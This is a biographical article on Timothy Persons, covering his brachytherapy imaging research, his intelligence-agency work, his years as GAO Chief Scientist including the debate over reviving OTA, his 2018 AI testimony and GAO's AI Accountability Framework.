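# Timothy Persons: intelligence research, GAO Chief Scientist and AI assurance at PwC

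## Education in physics and biomedical engineering, and work in the intelligence agencies

Timothy M. Persons is an American physicist and biomedical engineer. From July 2008 to 2022 he was Chief Scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits federal programs for the US Congress. Before that he spent about seven years in research for the US intelligence agencies, and afterwards he worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at the accounting and consulting firm PwC. In 2026 he started his own advisory firm.

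An audit is an independent examination of evidence to establish whether an organization's accounts, programs or systems meet set criteria. Financial audits are one kind of assurance, a broader service in which an independent professional reports on whether a claim or a system meets stated criteria, so that other people can rely on it. The Comptroller General heads GAO and serves a 15-year term, longer than any president has held office. GAO also produces technology assessments, which are studies that tell lawmakers what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises. In an interview for Wake Forest Magazine's *Tim Persons investigates weapons systems, homeland security and more*, Persons gave hydraulic fracturing as an example. The technique was making the United States more energy independent, but it carried environmental risks and used fresh water, and an assessment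 has to consider both sides.

The National Academy of Public Administration's profile page, *Timothy Persons*, has the fullest list of his posts. He joined the academy as a fellow in 2021.

| Years as listed | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Radiation physicist | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, radiation oncology |
| 1997–2001 | Graduate research fellow | Wake Forest University, biomedical engineering |
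| 2001–2003 | Technical director, quantum, biometrics and cybersecurity research | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| 2003–2008 | Technical director | Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) |
| 2008–2022 | Chief Scientist, later also a managing director | GAO |
| 2023–2026 | Partner, artificial intelligence | PwC |
| 2026– | Founder and chief executive | Beowulf Strategy, LLC |

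Profiles of this kind are usually based on information supplied by their subjects. Most of the entries agree with other documents, but the dates for IARPA must be wrong, because IARPA did not exist in 2003.

### Degrees and early research

Persons studied physics at James Madison University in Virginia (class of 1993) and earned a master's degree in nuclear physics at Emory University in 1995, according to Madison Magazine's *Distinguished contributors* (2017). He then worked for two years as a radiation physicist in North Carolina before going to Wake Forest, where he earned a master's in computer science in 2000 and a PhD in biomedical engineering in 2001. He told Wake Forest Magazine that Pete Santago, a computer science professor, had encouraged him to take the two degrees together. Another teacher, Don Gage, inspired him to consider a career in public service.

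Persons's doctoral research combined medical physics and computing. *Three‐dimensional tomosynthetic image restoration for brachytherapy source localization* (Persons, 2001) summarized his dissertation in the journal *Medical Physics*. In brachytherapy, doctors treat a tumor by implanting small radioactive sources, called seeds, in or near it. The dose falls off steeply with distance, so a seed a few millimeters out of place can leave part of the tumor undertreated and burn healthy tissue. For prostate and gynecological cancers, the organs at risk include the bladder, urethra and rectal wall, according to *Characterisation of a Silicon Photomultiplier Based Oncological Brachytherapy Fibre Dosimeter*.

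To calculate the dose, physicists need to know where the seeds ended up, but a single X-ray image doesn't show depth. The conventional method was to take two images, either at right angles or as a stereo pair, and work out each seed's depth from its position in both. Scale distortions and the poor visibility of some seeds limited accuracy, and Persons cited reported errors of 2 to 4 millimeters.

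He started instead from tomosynthesis, a technique that combines a limited number of X-ray views from different angles into a stack of slices through the body. Shifting the views and adding them up brings one chosen plane into focus. Everything above and below that plane stays in the picture as blur, which is the method's main weakness. Persons treated the blur as a mathematical problem to solve for the whole volume at once. Let f be the true three-dimensional object, g the blurred reconstruction and h the impulse response, meaning the smear that the procedure produces from a single point. Then

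g = h ∗ f + noise

The sign ∗ stands for convolution: replace every point of f with a copy of h, scaled to the brightness of that point, and add up the copies. Recovering f from g is called deconvolution. A Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, turns the convolution into a multiplication, G = H·F, and it might seem enough to divide G by H. But H is close to zero for some of the waves, and there the division inflates the noise. The Wiener filter, one of the standard methods that Persons extended to three dimensions, avoids this by estimating

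F ≈ H̄·G / (|H|² + K)

where H̄ is the complex conjugate of H and K is the ratio of noise power to signal power. Where H is large, K hardly matters and the formula amounts to plain division. Where H is small, K keeps the result from blowing up. He also worked with iterative methods, which begin with a guess at f and improve it step by step until its blurred version matches g.

All of this depends on knowing h accurately. To let the system calibrate itself, Persons calculated h from reference markers in the images, using their shadows to determine the geometry of each exposure.

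He tested the approach on a phantom, a physical model of a prostate containing seeds. The method located the seeds' centers to within a millimeter along two axes and to just over a millimeter along the third. That is a clear improvement on 2 to 4 millimeters, although a phantom holds still and has simpler anatomy than a patient, and the older figures came from other people's reports. A year earlier, Persons, Webber and colleagues (2000) had presented work on the same treatment in *Brachytherapy volume visualization*. Research on the problem continues. Ling, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Combining flat‐panel imaging with internal BB markers for precise HDR brachytherapy source localization*, simulated a detector under the treatment couch that finds a source from its own gamma rays, again using metal markers.

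### Biometrics and quantum cryptography at the National Security Agency

Persons joined the NSA in 2001. The agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and his research was on protection. *Timothy M. Persons, Ph.D*, a 2019 GAO biography for Congress, describes him as technical lead of the research groups for quantum information sciences and biometrics in the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate. Information assurance, which has little to do with the assurance auditors provide, means keeping data confidential, intact and available, and being able to prove who sent them.

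Biometrics is the recognition of people by bodily or behavioral traits, such as fingerprints, irises, faces or voices. A system takes a sample from a person and reduces it to a template, a compact set of numbers. When someone later asks for access, the system takes a fresh sample, scores its similarity to the template and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold. Authentication checks a claimed identity by comparing the sample with a single template, while identification searches a whole database to find out who an unknown person is. Two samples from the same finger never match exactly, so a stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users.

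Persons was technical director of the Human Interface Security Group. According to James Madison University's *GAO Chief Scientist to visit JMU March 19* (2009), the group researches, designs and tests new biometric systems for identification and authentication. It may have been related to the branch of Jeffrey Dunn, an NSA research manager, which studied new ways to protect access to Defense Department computers, according to the COPA Commission's profile *Jeffrey Dunn*. The government's uses of biometrics also include airport screening, border control and criminal investigation (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

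Quantum cryptography deals with a different threat. An eavesdropper can copy an ordinary encrypted message and store it until better computers or new mathematics break the code. Quantum key distribution lets two parties create a shared secret key in a way that eavesdropping leaves traces. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the original protocol in 1984.

1. The sender encodes random bits in the polarization of single photons, switching at random between two encodings, for example upright and diagonal.
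2. The receiver measures every photon in one of the two settings, also at random. The matching setting yields the bit, and the other yields a random result.
3. Over an ordinary channel, the two announce which settings they used, though not the bits. They keep only the photons for which the settings matched, about half.
4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits. If too many disagree, they throw the key away.

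An eavesdropper cannot copy a photon faithfully, so they have to measure it and send a replacement. Half the time the eavesdropper picks the wrong setting, and half of those replacements give the receiver a wrong bit. Intercepting every photon therefore causes errors in about a quarter of the bits the two parties keep, and the comparison will reveal these errors.

Turning this into equipment required its own research program. *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) describes the state of the field while Persons was working in it. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an NSA unit, paid for the study. Experimenters could by then distribute keys through dedicated optical fibers across a city, or over several kilometers of open air. But real light sources and detectors fell short of the idealized devices in the security proofs, and hardly anyone had tried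 to run the delicate signals alongside ordinary network traffic. The panel of 16 experts hoped for a set of practical technologies by 2014. Persons worked for the sponsor, so his absence from the panel is not surprising.

In *Federal Intelligence Award Goes to Persons*, a profile for the newspaper of the engineering society IEEE, Laday (2007) reported that Persons spent a first year learning cryptographic principles and then moved to ARDA as a technical director and program manager in its new quantum cryptography program. In 2005 he became technical director and chief scientist of the Disruptive Technology Office (DTO), the later name of ARDA. This account leaves little time for the biometrics post, which the National Academy of Public Administration places between 2001 and 2003. He may have held it alongside other duties, but its exact dates are uncertain.

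### IARPA and the intelligence fellowship

IARPA has no laboratories of its own. Like the Pentagon's DARPA, on which it was modeled, it pays outside scientists for high-risk research, in this case research that might give the intelligence agencies an advantage. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. Nobody could have held a post at ODNI in 2003, because it did not yet exist. According to ODNI, President George W. Bush signed the law creating the office on December 17, 2004, and it began work on April 22, 2005.

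IARPA was founded later still, in 2007 according to its *Our Mission* page, although an older IARPA page gave 2006. Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008) supports the later date. ODNI formally told Congress of its plan for the agency in January 2007, the House intelligence committee passed a bill to block it five months later, and the go-ahead came only in October. If Persons became technical director at the start, he held the post for nine to eighteen months before leaving for GAO in July 2008.

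The listing for 2003 to 2008 appears to cover one continuous period in a unit that changed its name and parent organization, with the unit listed under its final name. According to AFCEA's *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, IARPA absorbed three existing units, including the DTO, formerly ARDA. In early 2007, Laday wrote that Persons had spent more than four years at the DTO, which puts his arrival at about the end of 2002.

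Persons's title at IARPA has become grander over the years, but the older one, "technical director", has the best support. It appears in biographies from 2009 and 2019. An earlier National Academy of Public Administration page, *Timothy Persons*, describes him as a co-founder. The Academy's current page describes him as IARPA's "inaugural Chief Technology Officer", though its list of his posts still has "Technical Director". As chief scientist of one of the merged units, he was well placed to help set up the new organization, so "co-founder" may be a fair description. But Defense One named Steve Nixon and Tim Murphy as the acting directors who got IARPA started and Lisa Porter as its first permanent director, and did not mention Persons.

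The fellowship is easier to verify. On December 15, 2006, John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, presented awards, each with a $200,000 research grant, to ten scientists and engineers from the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Fellows Award Winners Announced* (2006) lists Persons as technical director and chief scientist of the DTO. It gives his doctorate as "Image Systems Engineering", which fits his dissertation but differs from the degree named everywhere else. GAO's biography dates the fellowship to 2007, perhaps because the research began then.

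Persons told Laday that he might spend the money on slowed or "stopped" light, very fast computers built from ordinary parts, or an unusual computational imaging system. According to GAO, he used the fellowship for computational imaging. In that field, the sensor does not have to record a recognizable picture, because an algorithm reconstructs one from the measurements, much as Persons had reconstructed the positions of seeds from blurred X-ray views.

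Secrecy limits what outsiders can check about the rest. ODNI withheld the name of one of the ten fellows because of that person's sensitive position, and IARPA's budget was classified. The Academy's current page credits Persons with five technology roadmaps at IARPA and, at the NSA, with an "AI/ML biometrics portfolio" and a "launch-ready" system for quantum key distribution. None of these appears in the biographies of 2009 and 2019. The description of the biometrics work is plausible, since machine learning is commonly used to match faces and fingerprints, though its wording is more fashionable than that of the earlier descriptions. The quantum system is harder to judge. If "launch-ready" refers to a satellite, the NSA was well ahead of what the 2004 panel expected, which was that its ten-year goal would only prepare for use in space. A classified program could have been that far ahead,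 but no public document cited in his biographies shows that it was.

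## Chief Scientist at GAO and the building of its technology team

Persons joined GAO in July 2008, as the agency was making technology assessment a permanent part of its work. Congress had asked for a trial in 2002, and by January 2006 GAO had completed four assessments, on border biometrics, cybersecurity, wildfires and cargo containers. For fiscal year 2008, Congress let the agency spend up to $2.5 million on such studies. GAO created the post of Chief Scientist at about the same time, according to the science plan GAO (2019) sent to Congress. The first assessment after Persons arrived, on detecting explosives on passenger trains, came out in July 2010.

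As Chief Scientist, Persons advised members of Congress and GAO's auditors on technical questions. He also co-directed the Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering, a group of scientists, engineers and operations researchers, according to Business of Government's *Dr. Timothy Persons*. Its scientists helped with more than 100 GAO reports a year, most of them audits, which look back at how a program has worked rather than ahead as technology assessments do.

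The center's engineers wrote guides for managing large federal projects, covering cost estimates, schedules and technology readiness. GAO develops each guide with outside experts, publishes a draft for one or two years of public comment, and then works through the comments. Its auditors use the finished guides to evaluate federal projects. Using the cost guide, for example, they judged the Navy's estimate for the Columbia-class submarine too optimistic. The White House budget office also based its own cost-estimating guidance on the cost guide.

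### How GAO assesses a technology: the case of climate engineering

Persons signed GAO's *Climate engineering* (2011), an assessment of deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate. Eddie Bernice Johnson, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, requested it. GAO gives requests from committee leaders priority over those from ordinary members, and the Comptroller General can also start a study without a request. Once GAO accepts a request, it makes the final decision on the questions and methods. For this assessment, it examined the state of the technology, experts' views on future research, and public opinion. The work ran from January 2010 to July 2011.

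Persons's team began with the scientific literature and interviews, and sorted the proposals into two groups. Carbon dioxide removal would, for example, capture the gas from the air chemically and store it underground, or fertilize the ocean with iron so that algae absorb more of it. Solar radiation management would reflect more sunlight back into space through methods such as brightening clouds or spraying fine particles into the stratosphere.

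The team then judged each technology on its maturity, potential effectiveness, cost and possible consequences. It measured maturity with technology readiness levels, a standard engineering scale from 1 to 9, and counted anything below 6 as immature. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air scored highest, at 3, because researchers had demonstrated a laboratory prototype and stored the gas underground in field tests. Every other removal technology scored 2 because scientists had worked out the principles and a possible use but had not proved the concept by experiment. None of the methods for reflecting sunlight scored above 2.

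The technologies had problems beyond low readiness. Removing enough carbon dioxide to matter might take impractical amounts of land or money. Putting particles in the stratosphere might greatly reduce summer rain in India and northern China. Reflecting sunlight would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so if the effort stopped, temperatures would rise to the level they would have reached with that much carbon dioxide and no reflection.

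For the second question, GAO consulted 45 experts. Six outside experts helped build four future scenarios and others responded to them, which gave people from different fields something concrete to debate. Most of the experts wanted significant research to start now or soon, many of them because effective technology might take two decades or more to develop. A few opposed it, objecting most strongly to the risks of the research itself or of using its results. Some experts warned that a single country might go ahead with a technology that affected its neighbors.

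GAO also surveyed 1,006 American adults in the summer of 2010. Most were unfamiliar with climate engineering. After reading a short explanation, about 50 to 70 percent were open to research, and about 50 to 75 percent were concerned about safety. These answers are weak evidence of settled public opinion, since many respondents had only just learned of the subject.

GAO then held a meeting of experts. Since 2001 it has had a contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to help it find and convene suitable experts. The participants discussed the preliminary findings, and Persons's team later asked them further questions. The team then sent a full draft to those who had agreed to review it. This is an efficient way to catch technical errors, but the reviewers had already helped shape the work they were checking.

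GAO concluded that climate engineering was not yet an option for dealing with climate change. In a recorded GAO interview, *Issues Surrounding Climate Engineering Technologies* (2011), Persons said such proposals aimed to "unengineer what we have inadvertently engineered".

The report discussed policy implications, but it came before GAO began setting out policy options, which are possible courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. GAO added these to its assessments in 2019, after members of Congress and their staff asked for them. Persons (2019), in *Science and Technology*, his written testimony to Congress, gave an assessment of irrigation as an example. GAO had modeled farms' water consumption with unpublished Department of Agriculture data that few outside researchers could have obtained. It found that efficient irrigation equipment alone might not save water, and offered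 two options for addressing the problem.

### Why GAO created a new team in 2019

Congress once had an agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974 and produced about 750 studies. A board of 12 members of Congress, split evenly by party and chamber, oversaw it. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, Congress withdrew OTA's funding, and the office closed in 1995. Representative Frank Lucas recalled at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing *Experts Needed* (2019) that many Republicans at the time thought OTA duplicated other agencies' work and had lost its neutrality. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it.

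Both parties later regained interest in better scientific advice. In the report accompanying the 2019 budget for the legislative branch, Congress encouraged GAO to reorganize its science work under a new office. GAO launched the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team in January 2019. Persons and John Neumann led it together as managing directors, and Persons remained Chief Scientist. Three of the team's four groups came from elsewhere in GAO.

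| STAA group | Staff | Origin | Yearly output before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Assessment and Technical Assistance | Scientists and engineers | Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering | One to three major assessments and one to three audits |
| Science and Technology Program Oversight | Policy analysts | Natural Resources and Environment team | Nine or more audits |
| Engineering Sciences | Operations researchers | Center for Science, Technology, and Engineering | Supported reviews of cost, schedule and readiness; no total given |
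| Innovation Lab | Data scientists, statisticians and operations researchers | New | None |

GAO's technology functions had 49 full-time staff in early 2019. The agency planned to reach 70 that fiscal year, at about $15 million a year, and thought it might eventually need 100 to 140. In December, Persons told the House committee that the team had passed 70 and that more than 90 percent had advanced degrees. His written testimony, however, counted 59 people with a master's or doctorate, which would be about 84 percent of 70. The team later grew to more than 100.

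The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counted only 16 full assessments from 2002 to 2019. They typically took 8 to 16 months, often too long for a committee preparing a bill. STAA therefore introduced Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explanations that take four to six weeks to produce. The first four covered blockchain, hypersonic weapons, opioid vaccines, and software that interprets DNA evidence. The one on DNA software led to a request for a full assessment.

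### The Innovation Lab

Persons founded the Innovation Lab, according to MeriTalk's *Dr. Timothy Persons*, a profile from his years at GAO. Its purpose was to test new technology and turn it into methods that auditors could use. For example, an auditor might traditionally check a sample of payments, but software can compare every payment with other records and flag unusual ones. The lab was also responsible for combining large datasets, auditing cloud systems and internet-connected devices, and following developments in machine learning that might affect financial audits.

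GAO hired its first Chief Data Scientist in October 2019 to lead this work. Its February 2021 organization chart lists Taka Ariga as Chief Data Scientist and director of the lab (GAO, 2021). The lab's best-known product is the AI Accountability Framework, a 2021 guide.

### Could GAO replace the closed office?

The House committee held its hearing on December 5, 2019. Johnson, who had requested the climate study and now chaired the committee, asked the witnesses whether Congress should bring back a modernized OTA or give GAO the means to fill the gap.

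Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA who had moved to the National Academies, thought that GAO still needed to improve a great deal after 17 years. OTA had recruited staff for each study and involved panels, contractors and workshops. GAO made modest use of outside experts by comparison and relied mainly on internal review. Most of its assessments had not been formally requested by the responsible committees, and none had been requested by both parties in both chambers.

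The climate assessment supports some of this. It consulted widely, with 45 experts and a national survey, but participants in the expert meeting also reviewed the draft, and the request came from one member of one party. Persons replied that nearly a dozen committees were asking for GAO's work, but the list in his testimony covered science and technology projects in general, including audits, so it did not settle Blair's point about assessments. He had a better answer on quality, because GAO had just published a handbook on designing technology assessments and was inviting public comment for a year.

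Some members of Congress wanted OTA back. Bill Foster, a Democrat, complained that GAO's priorities left junior members with little chance of getting a study. Sean Casten had used OTA reports as a young consultant to learn the theoretical limits of new energy technologies. After the office closed, he said, federal agencies paid his firm for analysis that OTA had once supplied. Bill Posey, a Republican, doubted that voters would want to restart an agency that he said had already failed, and he cited an allegation that an OTA paper on missile defense had revealed sensitive information.

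Persons estimated that doubling STAA to 140 people would roughly double its $15 million cost, before any spending on outside experts. OTA had a similar number of staff when it closed, and Blair put its last budget at $25 million, or about $37 million in 2019 dollars.

Congress had also commissioned an independent review, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019). Its panel of five fellows favored strengthening existing agencies and adding a small advisory office, over strengthening the agencies alone or creating a new one. Panel member Michael McCord told the committee that the new office might cost $5 million to $10 million a year. It would scan for coming developments, help committees recruit scientific advisers and coordinate the work of the other agencies. Congress would review the results after two years.

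The panel also wanted GAO to separate its assessment staff from its auditors as far as possible. A federal scientist might hesitate to speak openly to someone whose colleagues could later use the conversation in a critical audit. Persons answered that GAO had been doing both kinds of work for almost two decades, and compared its auditing standards to the scientific method. His answer addressed the rigor of GAO's work but did little to ease the concern about speaking openly. GAO's plan did more to address that concern, with separate standards for assessments and staff who would work mainly on them.

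The case against reviving OTA was largely political. McCord said that the panel did not oppose a revival, but that Congress had declined to fund one for almost 25 years and a modest reform was more likely to last. When Casten asked him for a nonpolitical reason, McCord again cited the odds of success. The review is therefore useful for judging what Congress might accept, but it doesn't show that GAO would give better advice than a new OTA.

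Persons said GAO was willing and able to take on the work and would coordinate with OTA if Congress revived it. The House had included $6 million for OTA in its 2020 spending bill, but the final budget left the money out. The debate then turned to STAA's independence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* favored building on STAA, which already had funding, the scarcest resource. It cited a failed bill that would have given STAA its own legal powers and budget line.

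### The figures in his biography

The National Academy of Public Administration made Persons a fellow two years after its review. In his online biography, it credits him with expanding the Innovation Lab "77-fold" and quadrupling GAO's yearly output on science and technology. GAO's published records offer a starting point for checking these figures but do not confirm them.

The first is hard to interpret because the biography doesn't specify what grew. If it was staff, a lab that began with one person would have ended with 77, about as many as all of STAA employed at the end of 2019. It could instead have been a budget or a volume of data that started close to zero.

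A fourfold rise in output is easier to believe, though how easy depends on what counts as output. Before 2019, the groups that became STAA issued at least 11 assessments and audits a year, so quadrupling the total would mean 44 or more. Quadrupling the assessments alone would mean 4 to 12 a year. Counting two-page Spotlights would make either target much easier to reach. The biography also mentions a 97 percent cut in the time needed to authorize new computer systems but does not give the time before or after.

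GAO described his role in more restrained terms. When he left for PwC, a spokesperson thanked him for "his contributions to the creation of" STAA, according to FedScoop's *GAO names Karen Howard as acting chief scientist*.

### His successors and GAO's current plans

Howard, an environmental chemist, had directed technology assessments at GAO for three years and had helped prepare Persons's 2019 testimony. She served as acting chief scientist while GAO searched for a permanent replacement. In December 2023, GAO (2023) announced that it had appointed Sterling Thomas, previously chief scientist at the nonprofit research institute Noblis. Thomas had worked on synthetic biology and on using AI to detect cyberattacks, with some funding from IARPA, Persons's former agency.

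GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, released in October 2026, still includes assessments of emerging technologies and their policy implications (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). GAO also intends to examine how well AI policies and regulations work and what AI means for national security, including the risks of autonomous systems and hostile use. To do this, it wants to hire specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity more quickly, at a time when its IT unit has lost many staff.

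## His work on AI at GAO: the 2018 testimony and the 2021 Accountability Framework

In July 2017, GAO held a two-day forum on AI in Washington with 21 experts from universities, companies, government and nonprofit groups, whom the National Academies helped choose. Persons and James-Christian Blockwood, GAO's head of strategic planning, led the technology assessment that followed, *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released in March 2018. Persons presented it at a House hearing that June, where he and a co-founder of OpenAI disagreed about how soon AI might match human intelligence. In 2021 he co-signed GAO's AI Accountability Framework, a guide to managing and auditing AI systems.

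### The 2018 assessment

The assessment focused on four sectors where AI could have serious consequences. In cybersecurity, AI can find weaknesses and detect attacks, but attackers can also manipulate it. Automated vehicles might reduce road deaths, though their decisions can be hard to explain after a crash. Police and courts were using algorithms to predict where crime would occur, identify suspects by their faces and estimate whether a convicted person would reoffend, which raised concerns about bias and civil rights. Financial firms were using AI to advise clients, price risk and look for fraud. They had to ensure that AI-based credit decisions complied with fair-lending laws.

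GAO divided the history of AI into three waves, following John Launchbury of DARPA. In the first wave, human experts wrote the rules, as they still do for tax software. Second-wave systems use machine learning to work out rules from data. They recognize speech and images well, but users often cannot tell why a system reached a particular answer. Third-wave systems, which GAO thought were just beginning, would adapt to new situations and explain their reasoning.

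GAO also distinguished narrow AI, built for particular tasks, from general AI, which would match or exceed human intelligence across the range of situations people deal with. It gave a chatbot that answered questions about one product as an example of narrow AI, and the fictional computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an example of general AI.

As with the climate assessment, forum participants reviewed the draft. This time, two experts who had not attended also reviewed it, which gave GAO a more independent check.

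### How soon could general AI arrive?

On June 26, 2018, Persons told two subcommittees of the House science committee that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). GAO's written statement for the same hearing was more cautious, attributing to "some observers" the view that general AI was unlikely for decades (Persons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That wording came from the March assessment. Persons dropped the attribution and added "if at all" when he spoke, so the stronger forecast was his own and not a GAO finding.

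Many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. A 2016 White House report had also put it at least that far off, according to Slator, a translation industry trade publication. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said much the same in her opening remarks.

Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, disagreed. He said the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in all. The usual improvement in computer chips would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period.

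Brockman expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology, which would mean about 17 more doublings, or a further 140,000-fold increase. He claimed that nobody could confidently rule out general AI arriving in that time, though he did not predict that it would. He recommended that governments start measuring progress so that they could forecast it.

Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, asked Brockman whether GAO had missed something, and then asked Persons to respond. Persons agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were advancing together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the pace. He said that working with large, complex datasets was harder than it sounded, and that human intelligence was difficult to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it. GAO's experts, he said, expected AI mainly to help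 people do things better, not to replace them.

This left Brockman's main point unanswered. If nobody understands intelligence, nobody knows how much computing power it requires, which is a reason to be unsure of the date rather than to expect a late one. The remark about helping people was about how they would use AI, not what it could do. Brockman's argument also had a gap, because his figures measured what went into AI systems and he had no way of converting computing power into a level of ability.

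They were also forecasting slightly different things. OpenAI defined general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without meeting GAO's, which covered the whole range of human situations.

Bill Foster, who wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that the forum had taken place almost a year before the hearing. He thought expert opinions on AI went out of date faster than that.

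By late 2026, Brockman's position had held up better. A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove new mathematical theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision, so it does not fit GAO's description of narrow AI. Persons's forecast has not strictly failed, because he said "fully achieved" and the models are still unreliable at some work that skilled people do routinely. But after only eight years, his "if at all" has become much harder to defend. The division into narrow and general AI also left no obvious place for systems whose abilities are broad but uneven.

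### His views on jobs, risk and regulation

Persons was less certain about employment, telling Lipinski that "nobody really knows" what the effect will be. He thought call-center and retail jobs were vulnerable in the near term, while demand for skills that complement AI would grow in the long term. He was hopeful because earlier technologies had often led to more jobs overall. When Randy Weber, a Republican from Texas, asked whether the new jobs would be worth the disruption, Persons agreed and gave the example of toll collectors, whom electronic payment had freed to "perhaps do other things", but he offered no evidence of what those workers went on to do. He suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect better data, since no federal source tracked AI's effects on employment comprehensively.

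Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the worst predictions about AI. Brockman had already warned of machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly, and of people subverting AI systems for malicious purposes. Persons wanted lawmakers to be "clear-eyed" about risks and not let science fiction guide them. The risks of an automated car differ from those of a lending algorithm, he said, so people who know each field should identify them. He did expect both attackers and defenders to become more sophisticated as AI improved.

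Persons called for research into explainability, or how to show the way a system reached its result, and for standards to go with it. He also supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, without immediately having to follow all the usual rules. Financial regulators had used them to discover unexpected risks, and he wanted them in transport and health care too. In the written testimony, GAO attributed these ideas to forum participants. Persons gave them more weight by presenting them as his own recommendations.

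The same is true of his view that regulators should compare AI with the status quo. "It's always risk versus risk," he said. One forum participant had argued that the baseline should be current practice, because demanding perfection would block useful systems. On this view, an automated car is an improvement if it crashes less often than human drivers.

Comparing a model's average performance with that of the previous method is sensible, but an average can hide harm to particular people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which contains the AI Accountability Framework, describes a model that hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra help. Its developers left out race but used past spending on care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and recommended too few of them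 for help. Such a model might still perform better on average than the previous method.

### How the AI Accountability Framework works

GAO began work on the framework in February 2020 and published it in June 2021. By then many governments and companies had adopted principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, but had given little detail on how an outsider could check whether anyone followed them. GAO held another forum, with 23 experts from 20 organizations, conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. It counted a practice as key if at least two independent sources described it as important, and then asked the forum's participants to check the draft. This method is good at finding what experts agree on, but it does not test whether organizations that follow the practices have better AI.

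The result was 31 key practices under four principles.

| Principle | Key practices | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Six for the organization, such as clear goals, assigned responsibilities and risk management; three for the system, such as legal compliance |
| Data | 8 | Five for data used to build the model, such as documenting its sources; three for data used in operation, such as security and privacy |
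| Performance | 9 | Four for individual components and five for the whole system, including tests for bias and human supervision |
| Monitoring | 5 | Three for continuing performance, including drift; two for whether to keep using the system or expand it |

For each practice, GAO listed questions for managers and auditors, followed by audit procedures. The procedures usually involve collecting and reviewing documents and interviewing the people responsible. In the health-care case, an auditor checking the choice of variables could have asked why spending was used as a measure of need. A separate practice, on bias, would have led the auditor to compare results for different groups of patients.

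Practice 4.2 deals with drift, the gradual change that can make a once-accurate system unreliable. Data drift is a change in the incoming data relative to the data used to train the model. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the incoming data and the outcome the model predicts. GAO expects an organization to decide in advance how much of each it will accept, based on the system's purpose and risks. A component that exceeds those limits may need retraining.

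The auditor has to determine whether the organization has set an acceptable range of drift, whether that range is based on a risk assessment and suits this particular use, and how the organization detects drift.

Here is an invented example. An agency uses a model to estimate the chance that a benefit claim contains an error, so that staff can check the riskiest claims. In the training data, 40 percent of claims arrived online, 35 percent by phone and 25 percent on paper. By June the shares are 60, 25 and 15 percent. The agency measures the change with a common statistic, the population stability index:

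D = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The three terms are about 0.081, 0.034 and 0.051, so D is about 0.17. This is above the agency's limit of 0.10, so the data have drifted too far.

To check for model drift, staff take claims that the model gives a 30 percent chance of error. The agency will accept a true error rate between 24 and 36 percent. Staff check 200 of these claims and find errors in 42, or 21 percent. That is below the range, but the margin of error for a sample this size is nearly 6 percentage points, so the true rate could still be acceptable. If they checked 800 claims and again found errors in 21 percent, the margin would be just under 3 points, and they could be fairly confident that the model had drifted.

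An auditor would first collect the monitoring plan and any documents explaining how the agency chose its limits. They would then review the statistical tests, perhaps recalculating them, and judge whether the limits suit the risk. The agency should tolerate less drift if a false alarm delays someone's rent money than if it takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time. Finally, the auditor would interview the developers, data scientists and program managers. Practice 4.3 covers whether the agency recorded the problem and what it did about it.

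GAO did not set numerical limits for drift or any other measure of performance, because the right limits depend on how a system is used. This makes the framework widely applicable, but it also means two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

### Who wrote it, and whether it was the first

Persons's biography says he "authored" the framework. Three officials signed the foreword: Taka Ariga of the Innovation Lab, then Persons, then Stephen Sanford, who headed strategic planning. The summary page lists only Ariga as the contact, but an appendix lists all three. GAO also credited more than two dozen other staff. Ariga explained the framework to the press and presented it to a Senate committee after Persons had left (Ariga 2023).

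Persons co-led the team that produced the framework and had founded the lab that Ariga ran, so he deserves a share of the credit. "Co-signed" or "oversaw" would describe his part better than "authored", which suggests that he wrote it alone. He has a stronger claim to credit for the 2018 assessment, because the Comptroller General named the Chief Scientist as one of its two leaders.

Some descriptions of the framework also call it a first. The INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, from a magazine for national audit offices, used the phrase "first-of-its kind". GAO's own report lists several earlier guides:

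- The Institute of Internal Auditors published an AI auditing framework in December 2017.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued an AI ethics framework in June 2020, with detailed technical questions and procedures.
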